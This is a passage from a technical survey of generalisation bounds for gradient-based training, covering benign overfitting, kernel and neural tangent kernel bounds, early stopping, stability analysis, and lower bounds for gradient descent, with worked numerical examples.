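Because the inputs have length at most 1, the variances of their d coordinates add up to at most 1. If the variances are equal, each is at most 1/d, and a label w*·x has a mean square of at most ‖w*‖²/d. This mean square is the expected squared error of a model that always predicts zero. If n and d grow in proportion, that error is at most of order 1/n, which falls faster than the bound.

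For n = 10,000, d = 40,000 and ‖w*‖ = 1, half the squared error of the zero predictor is at most 0.0000125. The theorem's confidence term alone is 0.058 at δ = 0.05, about 4,600 times as large. The conclusion is the same for losses that grow like the absolute error, which the theorem also allows. The zero predictor's risk is then at most 1/√d = 0.005. This is of order 1/√n, the same rate as the bound, but still less than a tenth of the confidence term.

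Training achieves little in this setting. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient flow started at zero stays in their span and ends at the projection of w* onto it. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the span is a random n-dimensional subspace, and the projection keeps a fraction n/d of ‖w*‖² on average. With n = d/4, the trained model still has 75 per cent of the zero predictor's squared error, however large n and d are. The 1/√n rate arises because the labels shrink as the dimension rises. To keep the labels at a constant size, ‖w*‖ would have to grow like √d, and the complexity term would stop falling, as in the example of the city with a million districts.

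The projection also gives a better bound on the distance. For a linear rule without noise, the flow from zero never moves further than ‖w*‖, so the eigenvalue ratio loosens the bound unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues also cover labels such as a nonlinear function of w*·x, for which a similar factor may be necessary. With ‖w*‖ as the radius, the bound for linear models limits the gap to 2‖w*‖/√n plus the confidence term, for any n and d and any loss whose slope is at most 1. For a fixed distribution, the zero predictor's error does not shrink as n grows, so the 1/√n rate is informative here.

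### Benign overfitting

The labels in Liu and colleagues' theorem contain no noise, although they describe it as a new case of benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. For inputs of length at most 1 and nearly equal variances, λmax stays bounded as n grows. The condition ‖y‖ ≤ a√λmax then limits the average squared label to order 1/n, and noise of any fixed variance would violate that condition.

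Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, do include noise. They study the shortest parameter vector that fits every label, which is where gradient flow from zero ends. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For the directions after the first k, they define two effective ranks:

r_k = (sum of the remaining vᵢ)/v_{k+1}, R_k = (sum of the remaining vᵢ)²/(sum of their squares).

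Both equal the number of remaining directions if the variances are equal, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constants, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess risk, and Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form. In the first k* directions, the model estimates its parameters as in ordinary regression, at a cost of about σ²/n each. The remaining directions absorb the noise. If there are many more of them than examples, the noise spreads over many parameters, each of which has little effect on a new prediction.

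Suppose n is 1,000 and the inputs have one direction of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 10⁻⁶. Then k* is 1 and R₁ is a million, so the noise adds about 0.002σ². If instead all d directions have equal variance and d = 4n, then n/R₀ is 1/4, and the noise adds at least a constant fraction of σ² for every n. With equal variances, overfitting is therefore benign only if d grows faster than n.

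For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, the condition for benign overfitting is restrictive. If the kth variance is k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1, where the variances decay barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues show that the condition is less restrictive when the dimension p grows with n. If the variances decay exponentially and a small equal variance is added in all p directions, overfitting is benign when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n.

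Liu and colleagues try to derive one of these decaying cases from their theorem by rescaling the coordinates, but rescaling changes which solution is shortest, and the derivation does not account for this. For example, with the single input (1, 1) and label 1, the shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5). Halving the second input coordinate turns this solution into (0.5, 1), but the shortest solution is now (0.8, 0.4).

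Fitting noise also lengthens the path. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) shows that a bound based on a ball can cope with this. If V is the total variance in the weak directions, a ball of radius about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/V) contains the shortest solution. For models in the ball that fit the training set exactly, the expected squared error is at most about

radius² × V/n = (σ + ‖w*‖√(V/n))².

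The radius grows like √n, but the bound approaches σ², the lowest possible error, as V/n goes to zero. In the example with a million weak directions, V is 1. With σ = 0.5 and ‖w*‖ = 1, the radius is 16.8 and the bound is 0.283, compared with σ² = 0.25. It is essential that the factors left out here approach 1, because an extra factor of 2 would raise the bound to 0.57 and keep it from ever approaching σ².

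### Kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. Kernel regression is linear regression on these features. The kernel matrix K, with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), replaces the Gram matrix, so θ is again 1/2 and c² is 2λmin(K)/n. If k(x, x) is at most 1 and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K stays bounded, Liu and colleagues again obtain a 1/√n bound. They prove it for two families of kernel.

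Kernels in the first family, such as the Gaussian kernel e^(−‖x−x′‖²), depend on the distance between inputs. For these kernels, Liu and colleagues fix the dimension d and let n vary. They assume that half the smallest distance between any two inputs stays above some q > 0 for every n. This is impossible if the inputs have length at most 1. Balls of radius q around the inputs would not overlap, and they would all have to fit into a ball of radius 1 + q, so n can be at most (1 + 1/q)^d. In two dimensions with q = 0.05, n can be at most 441.

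Allowing inputs of any length doesn't help if they are independent samples from one distribution. If we divide the space into cubes small enough that any two points in the same cube are less than 2q apart, at least one cube has positive probability. As n grows, the chance that this cube contains at least two samples approaches 1.

Close pairs of points strongly affect the eigenvalues. For n points spread uniformly over a square of side 1, the closest pair is typically about 0.8/n apart. With 10,000 points and the Gaussian kernel, this pair alone pushes λmin below about 6 × 10⁻⁹, while λmax is above 7,000. The square root of their ratio exceeds a million, and the complexity term is in the tens of thousands. The bound fails because of the distance estimate. If the target is w*·φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector, the flow from zero stays within a distance ‖w*‖ of its starting point, as before,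 and the 1/√n rate holds however close together the points are.

The second family consists of kernels ϱ(s), where s is the inner product of two inputs scaled so that s is close to 1 for an input with itself. In high dimensions, independent inputs are nearly orthogonal, so s is close to 0 for different inputs. Liu and colleagues use a known approximation:

K ≈ ϱ′(0) × (scaled Gram matrix) + (ϱ(1) − ϱ(0) − ϱ′(0)) × identity,

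plus a matrix that adds nearly the same amount to every entry. The identity part keeps λmin away from zero, and with n and d in proportion λmax also stays bounded when ϱ(0) = 0. The eigenvalue ratio is therefore under control, and no spacing assumption is necessary. But the theorem again requires ‖y‖ ≤ a√λmax(K), which forces the average squared label down to order 1/n. A model that predicts zero passes this test as well as it did for linear regression.

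### The tangent kernel of a very wide network

Consider a network with m hidden ReLU units and output (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x). The signs aᵣ are random and fixed, training changes only the hidden weights wᵣ, and all inputs have length 1. The gradient of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if unit r is on and zero if it is off. The inner product of the output gradients at two inputs is therefore x·x′ times the fraction of units that are on for both. As the width m grows, it approaches

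H(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′))/(2π),

which is 1/2 for an input with itself.

This tangent kernel hardly changes during training because the movement is spread over all m units. Each unit moves a distance of order 1/√m, so few units switch on or off. The network then behaves like kernel regression with the fixed kernel H. With fixed features, the shortest movement that changes the predictions from zero to y has length √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where H now stands for the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent from small initial weights travels at most this distance, plus errors that vanish for very wide networks.

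A classical bound that Chen and colleagues quote puts the complexity of a ball in a kernel model at radius × √(Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ))/n, which is radius/√(2n) here. Doubling it, as in the standard bound, gives

population risk ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + a term of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n)

for a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1. Here λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The width does not appear in the bound, and we can compute the first term before training.

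### True and random labels

If λᵢ and vᵢ now stand for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H, then

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ.

Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues give a small sum. Random signs have the same expected squared component along every eigenvector, so their sum averages Σ 1/λᵢ. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2 and Σ 1/λᵢ is at least 2n. For random labels, the first term of the bound is therefore typically 2 or more for every n, as it should be, because random labels can't be predicted.

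Suppose n is 1,000, ten eigenvalues are 25 and the other 990 are about 0.25. Suppose also that the labels are plus or minus one, or at least that their squares sum to 1,000.

| Labels | yᵀH⁻¹y | First term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in the top ten directions | 40 | 0.28 |
| 10 per cent of squared length in the other directions | 432 | 0.93 |
| Random signs, on average | 3,921 | 2.80 |

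The distance formula divides every component by the smallest eigenvalue. It would give 2.81 in all three rows, so it cannot separate true labels from random ones. Dividing each component by its own eigenvalue does separate them.

Arora and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the first term of the bound rose along with the test error. Under gradient flow, the error along vᵢ shrinks like e^(−λᵢt/n), so components with small eigenvalues take the longest to fit. Random labels have larger components along those eigenvectors, which is why networks fit them more slowly.

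For some targets, yᵀH⁻¹y stays bounded as n grows. H equals a quarter of the ordinary Gram matrix plus a positive semidefinite matrix. If the labels are β·x, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is therefore at most 2‖β‖, and the first term of the bound is at most about 2.8‖β‖/√n. Arora and colleagues prove that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖β‖^p for powers (β·x)^p with p = 1 or p even, and they prove a similar bound for sums of such functions. The result excludes higher odd powers because the power series of H contains only the first power and the even powers of x·x′.

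These proofs require enormous widths. The convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues start from requires a width m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³), where κ is the size of the initial weights, and the risk bound requires κ to be at most of order λ₀δ/n. For 1,000 examples, the factor n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Close pairs of inputs increase the required width further, because two inputs at a small angle φ push the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ below roughly φ/(2π), and λ₀ appears to the fourth power in the denominator of the width. The effect on the risk bound is smaller, since λ₀ appears there only inside a logarithm.

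Liu and colleagues prove a bound of order √(ln(n/δ)/n) for the same kind of network. They show that θ is 1/2 and c² is at least λmin(H)/n along the whole path, and use the complexity estimate of Arora and colleagues. Their initial weights have the usual size, about 1/√d per coordinate, which is closer to practice than a size that shrinks like 1/n. The result also covers more targets, including any function of β·x that is zero at zero and has bounded slope. But it needs the same assumptions as their theorem for linear regression, namely that n is below d and the labels are of order 1/√n. Under these assumptions, even the untrained network has a squared error of order 1/n for inputs of length at most 1.

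### How noise sets the stopping time

Noise of variance σ² adds σ² Σ 1/λᵢ to yᵀH⁻¹y on average, which is at least 2nσ². The tangent-kernel bound at convergence therefore stays above about 2σ for every n. Stopping early helps because the flow fits the directions with small eigenvalues last, and there are usually many of them. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), among others, with viewing early stopping as a filter on the eigenvalues.

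Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues of K/n. After training time T, the flow from zero has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−Tμᵢ) of the labels' component in direction i. This leaves two errors in the predictions at the training inputs:

- The part of the target not yet fitted. If the target is w*·φ(x) with ‖w*‖ ≤ 1, its mean square is at most the largest value of μe^(−2Tμ), which is 1/(2eT).
- The noise already fitted. Its mean square is at most (σ²/n) Σ min(1, Tμᵢ), where the sum roughly counts the directions with μᵢ above 1/T.

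The best stopping time T is roughly where 1/T equals the second limit. For μᵢ = 1/i², typical of functions on an interval whose slope has a finite mean square, the sum is about 2√T, so the best T is about (n/(2σ²))^(2/3). With n = 10,000, this is about 292 if σ² is 1 and 116 if σ² is 4. The squared error then shrinks as n^(−2/3), which is faster than 1/√n.

If μᵢ falls like i^(−2ν), the same calculation gives an error of order n^(−2ν/(2ν+1)), or n^(−4/5) for ν = 2. For any kernel with k(x, x) at most 1 and targets of bounded length, stopping at T = √n/σ guarantees an error of order at most σ/√n, because the μᵢ add up to at most 1 and so Σ min(1, Tμᵢ) is at most T. Faster eigenvalue decay improves on this 1/√n rate.

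Smoother targets improve the rate further, in line with the formula of Zhou and colleagues. With μᵢ = 1/i², raising the smoothness s from 1/2 to 1 reduces the error from order n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5).

Early stopping also keeps the radius small. If training stops at the time T when 1/T equals the limit on the fitted noise, the noise adds at most 1 to the squared distance on average. If the flow instead runs to convergence with μᵢ = 1/i², σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the noise alone moves the parameters a distance of about 5,800.

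In practice the target is unknown, so the stopping time must be chosen from the data. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives a rule that needs no held-out examples. In the form given in *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018), the rule stops training at the first step where 1/T falls below the noise level times (1/n) Σ min(1, Tμᵢ). With high probability, the mean squared error at the training inputs is then at most 12/T, or about 0.04 for T = 292. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the rule attains the best possible rate for several classes of kernel, including those for Sobolev spaces, whose functions have a given number of derivatives. In their simulations, the rule compared favourably with stopping on held-out data.

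*Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) proves similar optimality for a rule based on the discrepancy principle. The rule stops training when the training error has fallen to about the level expected from noise alone. In simulations, it performed about as well as cross-validation. For general convex losses there is no such filter formula, and the stopping time is derived from a stability analysis instead.

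### When interpolation beats early stopping

Early stopping does not always help when labels are noisy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derive an exact condition for when it helps in kernel gradient flow, with n and d growing in proportion. In their model, a fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow the sign of a linear rule and the rest are random signs. For a kernel ϱ(s), the kernel matrix again splits into a linear part with coefficient ϱ′(0) and an identity part with coefficient ϱ(1) − ϱ(0) − ϱ′(0). The model learns the rule through the linear part and fits individual training labels through the identity part, which has almost no effect on other predictions, much like the weak directions in benign overfitting.

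At convergence, the identity part has the same effect on new predictions as a ridge penalty, which is a charge on the squared length of the parameter vector in a linear model. Stopping early improves the classification error only if this built-in penalty is too weak, which happens when

(linear coefficient)/(identity coefficient) > 1/(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The right-hand side is 1.06 when 10 per cent of the labels are random and 0.19 when 50 per cent are. It does not depend on n/d or on the size of the initial weights. For the tangent kernel H, both coefficients are 1/4, so their ratio is 1 and early stopping helps only if more than about 11 per cent of the labels are random.

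When the two sides are equal, training to interpolation gives a lower error than any stopping time for any other kernel in the family. If the ratio is above the threshold, a well-chosen ridge penalty reaches the same optimum, but early stopping falls slightly short because it filters the eigenvalues differently. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite work by Stark and Steinberger (2025) and by Wu and colleagues (2026) that also finds that ridge regression and early stopping have different risks at their best settings. In the case they map in detail, stopping at the best time lowers the error by only a few tenths of a percentage point. With n/d fixed, the error does not go to zero for any stopping time, so these results concern when to stop, not how fast the error falls as n grows.

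They also trained image networks on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. For small networks and models with fixed features, the test error on cats and dogs rose late in training. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted all the random car labels. The kernel calculation proves that such behaviour is possible, but it cannot explain how these networks arrive at it, because it assumes fixed features and theirs change during training.

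## Stability and how long training may run

We can derive a stopping time from stability when no eigenvalue formula gives one. Stability limits how much the trained model changes when we replace one of the n training examples. If no single example changes the model much, the loss on a training example should be close to the loss on a fresh one. The argument doesn't require a class of models or a Łojasiewicz inequality.

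### From one replaced example to the generalisation gap

L now stands for the steepest slope, in the parameters, of the loss on any single example, and F for the training loss.

Suppose training on z₁, …, zₙ gives the parameters w. We then replace zᵢ with a fresh example z′ and train again from the same starting point, which gives w′. The expected loss of w on z′ is the expected population risk. Because zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution, we can exchange their names, so the expected loss of w on z′ equals the expected loss of w′ on zᵢ. The expected gap is therefore the average over i of the expected value of

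(loss of w′ on zᵢ) − (loss of w on zᵢ).

Both losses are measured on the same example, so they differ by at most L‖w − w′‖. If a single bound on ‖w − w′‖ holds for every training set and every replacement, training is uniformly stable, and the expected gap is at most L times that bound.

### How fast two trajectories separate

Chen and colleagues derive such limits for gradient flow. Let F and F′ be the two training losses, w(t) and w′(t) their flows, and r the distance between them. Then

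d(r²)/dt = −2 (w − w′)·(∇F(w) − ∇F′(w′)).

Adding and subtracting ∇F′(w) splits the difference of gradients into two parts. The first part, ∇F(w) − ∇F′(w), compares the two training sets at the same point. They differ in one example out of n, so its length is at most 2L/n. The second part, ∇F′(w) − ∇F′(w′), compares two points on the same training set, and its effect depends on the shape of the loss:

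- If F′ is convex, the inner product of this part with w − w′ is never negative, so it cannot push the trajectories apart.
- If F′ is γ-strongly convex, the inner product is at least γr², which pulls them together.
- If F′ is non-convex but β-smooth in the parameters, the inner product can be as low as −βr², which drives them apart.

Dividing by 2r gives dr/dt ≤ 2L/n in the convex case. The right-hand side gains a −γr term for strongly convex losses and a βr term for non-convex ones. Both flows start at the same point, so solving these inequalities from r = 0 gives the bounds in the table. The last column assumes n = 10,000, T = 10 and L = γ = β = 1.

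| Training loss | Limit on the separation at time T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ-strongly convex | 2L/(γn) | 0.0002 |
| Convex | 2LT/n | 0.002 |
| Non-convex | (2L/(βn))(e^(βT) − 1) | 4.4 |

An overparameterised linear model has flat directions in its training loss, so γ is zero and the convex limit applies.

In the convex case, the generalisation gap can actually grow with T. An example is a model with one parameter w and loss z·w, where z is plus or minus one with equal chance. Every w has a population risk of zero. If z̄ is the average of z over the sample, gradient flow from w = 0 reaches w = −z̄T at time T, and the training loss is −z̄²T. On average z̄² is 1/n, so the expected gap is T/n, half of the upper bound 2L²T/n. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, regard one-dimensional examples of this kind as a poor test of learning, because the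 gap becomes large only once the parameter reaches about √n in size and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

### The best stopping time for convex losses

Longer training widens the limit on the gap but lowers the training loss. To see how fast the training loss falls, fix any point w* at distance D from the start and follow the quantity

t(F(w) − F(w*)) + ½‖w − w*‖².

Its derivative along the flow is F(w) − F(w*) − ∇F(w)·(w − w*) − t‖∇F(w)‖². By convexity, the first three terms add up to at most zero, so the quantity never rises above its initial value of D²/2. At time T this gives

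F(w(T)) − F(w*) ≤ D²/(2T).

Now let w* be a minimiser of the population risk. It doesn't depend on the sample, so its expected training loss equals its population risk. Adding the limit on the gap gives

expected excess risk ≤ D²/(2T) + 2L²T/n.

The two terms are equal at T = D√n/(2L), where the sum is smallest:

expected excess risk ≤ 2LD/√n.

The number of parameters does not appear. With L = 1, D = 2 and n = 10,000, the best stopping time is 100.

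| Training time T | Optimisation error | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.202 |

In practice D is unknown. Stopping training at time √n/(2L) gives a bound of L(1 + D²)/√n, which is 0.05 in this example. A wrong guess for D therefore changes the constant but not the 1/√n rate.

In the city with a million districts, suppose every rent is 0.6. The population minimiser is then at distance D = 0.6 × √1,000,000 = 600, and the slope L along the path is at most 0.6. The bound is 7.2 for n = 10,000 and falls below 1 only after about 520,000 examples, when the sample covers a large share of the districts. The stability bound is therefore not misleadingly small in this problem either.

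The comparison point w* need not be a minimiser. This helps with logistic regression on separable classes, where the loss approaches zero only as the parameters go to infinity. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and a unit vector separates the classes with margin 0.5. The point at distance 10 in that direction has loss at most e^(−5) ≈ 0.007, so for n = 10,000 the expected population risk at the best stopping time is at most 0.007 + 0.2. The distance formula from the Łojasiewicz inequality is infinite for this loss if training never stops.

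If the flow starts at zero, training to convergence with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² gives the same guarantee as early stopping. The penalty makes the training loss λ-strongly convex, so the generalisation gap is at most 2L²/(λn). The penalty also raises the loss of the comparison point by λD²/2. With λ = 2L/(D√n), which is one over the best stopping time, the total is again 2LD/√n.

These bounds hold on average over samples. At the best stopping time, replacing one example can change the loss by an amount of order 1/√n, and McDiarmid's inequality then gives a deviation bound that does not shrink with n. With a fixed penalty, the change is only of order 1/n, which avoids this problem. *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability*, by Meng, Wang and colleagues, proves a high-probability bound for that setting, of order ln(1/δ)/√n plus the remaining optimisation error. This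 bound keeps falling as training continues, so it gives no reason to stop early. However, a fixed penalty leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. Without a penalty, a sharper inequality by Feldman and Vondrák (2019) recovers the 1/√n rate with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

### What finite steps add

For gradient flow, the limit for convex losses does not involve β, so it also holds for losses with kinks. Gradient descent on such losses adds an extra term, because the two runs can move in different directions in each step of size η, which can add at most 4L²η² to their squared separation. Over N steps this comes to at most 4L²η²N = 4L²ηT, where T = ηN. The runs can therefore end up 2L√(ηT) apart, in addition to a distance of order LT/n from the replaced example. If the convex loss is smooth and η is at most 2/β, convexity draws the runs together enough to cancel the extra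 term.

For L and D of about 1, the expected excess risk of gradient descent on convex losses with kinks is of order

1/T + √(ηT) + T/n,

a bound that Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, credits to Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar. For n = 10,000 and T = 100, the last two terms depend on the step size as follows.

| Number of steps | Step size η | √(ηT) | T/n |
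|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 |
| n^1.5 = 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| n² = 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient flow | approaches 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

All four rows have the same training time, which is of the right order for a rate of 1/√n. But the bound is useless with only n steps. Gradient descent needs about n² steps for the gradient flow guarantee to apply to it.

### Lower bounds for gradient descent

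Gradient descent needs on the order of n² steps on some convex problems, so the requirement is not just a weakness of the proof. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) construct a convex problem on which gradient descent with step size η has an excess risk of order η√T + 1/(ηT) after T steps. With the best step size, this is of order T^(−1/4), so reaching an excess risk of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, or n² steps when ε = 1/√n.

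One of the construction's two ingredients makes gradient descent unstable. For nearly all examples, the loss is the largest coordinate of w, or zero if no coordinate is positive. A rare example, expected about once in n draws, has a loss with a very slight slope that pushes every coordinate up. If the sample does not contain this example, gradient descent stays at zero. If it does, the first step makes all coordinates slightly positive, the second lowers one of them to about −η, the third lowers another, and so on. After N steps, about N coordinates are near −η, so w is about η√N = √(ηT) from zero. This happens because the steps overshoot, whereas gradient flow would only bring each coordinate back to zero.

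Instability alone does no harm here, because all these end points have nearly the same population risk. The other part of the construction, from earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, gives some end points a higher population risk. Each example switches on a random half of the coordinates, and its loss includes the squared size of w in them. If there are enough coordinates, some are off in all n training examples, so moving along them does not increase the training loss. But they are on in half of all new examples, so moving along them raises the population risk. Amir and colleagues combine the two parts so that gradient descent steps along exactly these coordinates.

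A given coordinate is off in all n examples with probability 2^(−n), so the construction needs exponentially many coordinates. With 100 examples and 100 steps, the theorem requires about 4 × 10³³ dimensions. Later work reduced this number:

- Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, prove the same lower bound in a dimension of order n² when N = n. They use a code from Feldman (2016), which packs exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions into about n dimensions. Their losses are differentiable, so the result does not depend on how the algorithm picks a gradient at a kink.
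- Livni needs only a dimension of order n + N^(1/3). Earlier constructions used up a new coordinate at almost every step. In Livni's, gradient descent raises the same coordinates repeatedly, so d coordinates are enough for about d³ steps.

For general d, Livni proves that the excess risk is at least a constant times min(d/n, 1) × min(√(ηT), 1), provided N is at most of order d³. With the common choice η = 1/√N, the second factor is 1, so gradient descent can need as many examples as there are parameters, just as the worst minimiser of the training loss can. The constant is about 1/139,000, so the theorem establishes a rate but does not show that the excess risk would be noticeable on any real problem.

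One-pass stochastic gradient descent avoids this failure. It uses each example for one step and then discards it, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. With η = D/(L√n), the average of its parameters has an expected excess risk of at most LD/√n after n steps. For n = 10,000 this takes 10,000 gradients of single examples, whereas n² steps of full-batch gradient descent take 10¹² such gradients. Amir and colleagues prove that even with a penalty, gradient descent still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps.

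Stability does not explain this advantage, since stochastic gradient descent is just as unstable on the first part of the construction. Training loss does not reliably indicate performance on new data either. Schliserman and colleagues construct another problem on which one-pass stochastic gradient descent has the optimal rate on new data, although its training loss stays a constant amount above the minimum.

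For linear models, these failures cannot happen inside a ball of fixed radius, because the BX/√n bound covers every parameter vector in the ball, whatever path gradient descent took to reach it. The lower bounds rely on convex losses that depend on the parameters in more complicated ways. For such losses, uniform convergence over a ball can require a sample size as large as the dimension.

### Training for too long

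The lower bound √(ηT) vanishes as η goes to zero, so it does not show that gradient flow can overfit. The stability bound for the flow becomes useless when T is of order n, and Burla and Livni show that overfitting can actually occur somewhat later. For every n they construct a convex problem in 6n dimensions in which, with probability at least 1/2, every model whose training loss is within order n^(−1.5) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. By the estimate D²/(2T), gradient flow reaches this accuracy at a training time of order n^1.5.

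The problem has 2n equally likely examples, so a training set of n leaves at least half of them unseen. Feldman's code assigns a direction to every pattern of 2n plus and minus signs. The loss on example i penalises alignment with any direction whose pattern has a plus at position i. One pattern has minus signs at the training examples and plus signs everywhere else, so moving along its direction adds no penalty in training but is penalised on every unseen example.

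On its own, this loss does not make gradient flow overfit, because zero is also a minimiser. Burla and Livni therefore add a linear term that makes a separate block of parameters record which examples are in the sample. A further convex term uses this record to pull gradient flow towards the matching bad direction, but only weakly, which is why overfitting takes so long.

For any training time T above √n, there is a loss on which gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order √(T/n^1.5), up to a constant limit. This lower bound depends on the step size η only through T, so smaller steps do not remove it, although the hard loss may differ from one step size to another. For n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the best training time is about 100, the stability bound becomes useless at about 10,000, and overfitting is known to be possible from about 1,000,000. It is not known what can happen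 between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The lower bound also does not cover smooth losses, whose excess risk is unknown when T exceeds n.

### Non-convex losses

For non-convex losses, the bound on the separation between the two flows grows exponentially with training time. The separation can grow this fast when training starts on top of a ridge. Suppose the training loss near the start is −βw²/2, plus a slope of L/n in one direction from the original example or in the opposite direction from its replacement. After time T, the two flows are exactly (2L/(βn))(e^(βT) − 1) apart. With β = L = 1 and n = 10,000, this distance reaches 1 at T = 8.5. Doubling n delays this only until T = 9.2.

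A Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition shortens training, but rarely enough. If the remaining loss starts at 1 and falls like e^(−αT), it reaches 1/√n at T = (ln n)/(2α), as before. The limit on the gap is then of order

n^(β/(2α) − 1).

The rate α is twice the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant μ, so the exponent is κ/4 − 1, where κ = β/μ is the condition number.

| Condition number κ | β/α | Order of the limit on the gap |
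|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | n^(−0.75) |
| 2 | 1 | n^(−0.5) |
| 4 | 2 | constant |
| 20 | 10 | n⁴ |

The target rate of 1/√n therefore requires a condition number of at most 2, and at a condition number of 4 the bound no longer shrinks as n grows. Neural networks have far larger condition numbers.

A decaying step size appears to improve stability, but it also slows training. With a learning rate of 1/(β(t+1)), Chen and colleagues obtain a separation of only 2LT/(βn), but the parameters follow the same path more slowly, and the remaining loss falls only like (1 + T)^(−α/β). The loss takes a time of order n^(β/(2α)) to reach 1/√n, which leads to the same limit on the gap as before. Lei makes a similar point about stochastic gradient descent, where steps that decay like 1/t keep the method stable but reduce the training loss very slowly.

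The exponential limit can be very pessimistic, because it assumes that throughout training the loss curves downwards along the direction of separation as steeply as β allows. The proof only needs a limit ν on the downward curvature between the two trajectories, so ν can replace β. If νT is at most 1, the separation is at most 1.72 times the convex limit. This could apply to the deep networks whose loss Elkabetz and Cohen found to be close to convex along the training path. It would still require a limit on the curvature between the two trajectories, which cannot be determined from a single training run. Chen and colleagues instead limit the effect of the exponential growth by combining stability with Rademacher complexity in the loss path kernel bound.

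### Bounds for every point of the trajectory

The bounds so far apply to a stopping time fixed before training. Choosing it after looking at the run requires a bound on the largest generalisation gap along the whole trajectory. One approach is to derive such a bound from the geometry of the set of models visited during training.

Early bounds of this kind used fractal dimension, which measures how fast the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. This is of little use for gradient flow, because every path of finite positive length has dimension 1. It also fails for practical training, where the recorded trajectory is a finite set of points with dimension 0. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) replaces fractal dimension with measures that suit finite sets, and finds that they correlate strongly with test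 performance across several kinds of network and data.

One of these measures, the lifetime sum, is in its simplest form the total length E of the shortest tree of straight segments connecting all the points. The trajectory also connects them, so E is at most the path length. The other measure, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that remain distinct at a chosen resolution. Two points at distance x, in units of that resolution, have magnitude 2/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 1 to 2 as they move apart.

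In the form that Leroux and colleagues give, for losses between 0 and 1, the lifetime bound is

largest gap ≤ 2√(2 ln(1 + 4L√n E)/n) + 2/√n + 3√((I + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound depends on the length only through a logarithm, which is a large improvement on a complexity term proportional to the radius. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and E = 50, the first two terms add up to 0.11. The data dependence term, here written I, is again the problem. Gradient flow from a fixed start is deterministic, so if each example takes one of M equally likely values and different training sets give different trajectories, I is n ln M. Even for M = 2, the last term is then above 1.7, so the bound is vacuous for every n.

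*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* removes I by assuming that the whole trajectory is stable. Suppose that after we replace J examples, every model on the old trajectory has a counterpart on the new one whose loss differs by at most Js on any example. The proof divides the sample into groups of J and replaces one group at a time with fresh examples. The trajectory then depends only weakly on the group, so symmetrisation works within it at a cost proportional to Js. The result is

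expected largest gap ≤ 2 × (Rademacher complexity on J fresh examples) + 2Js.

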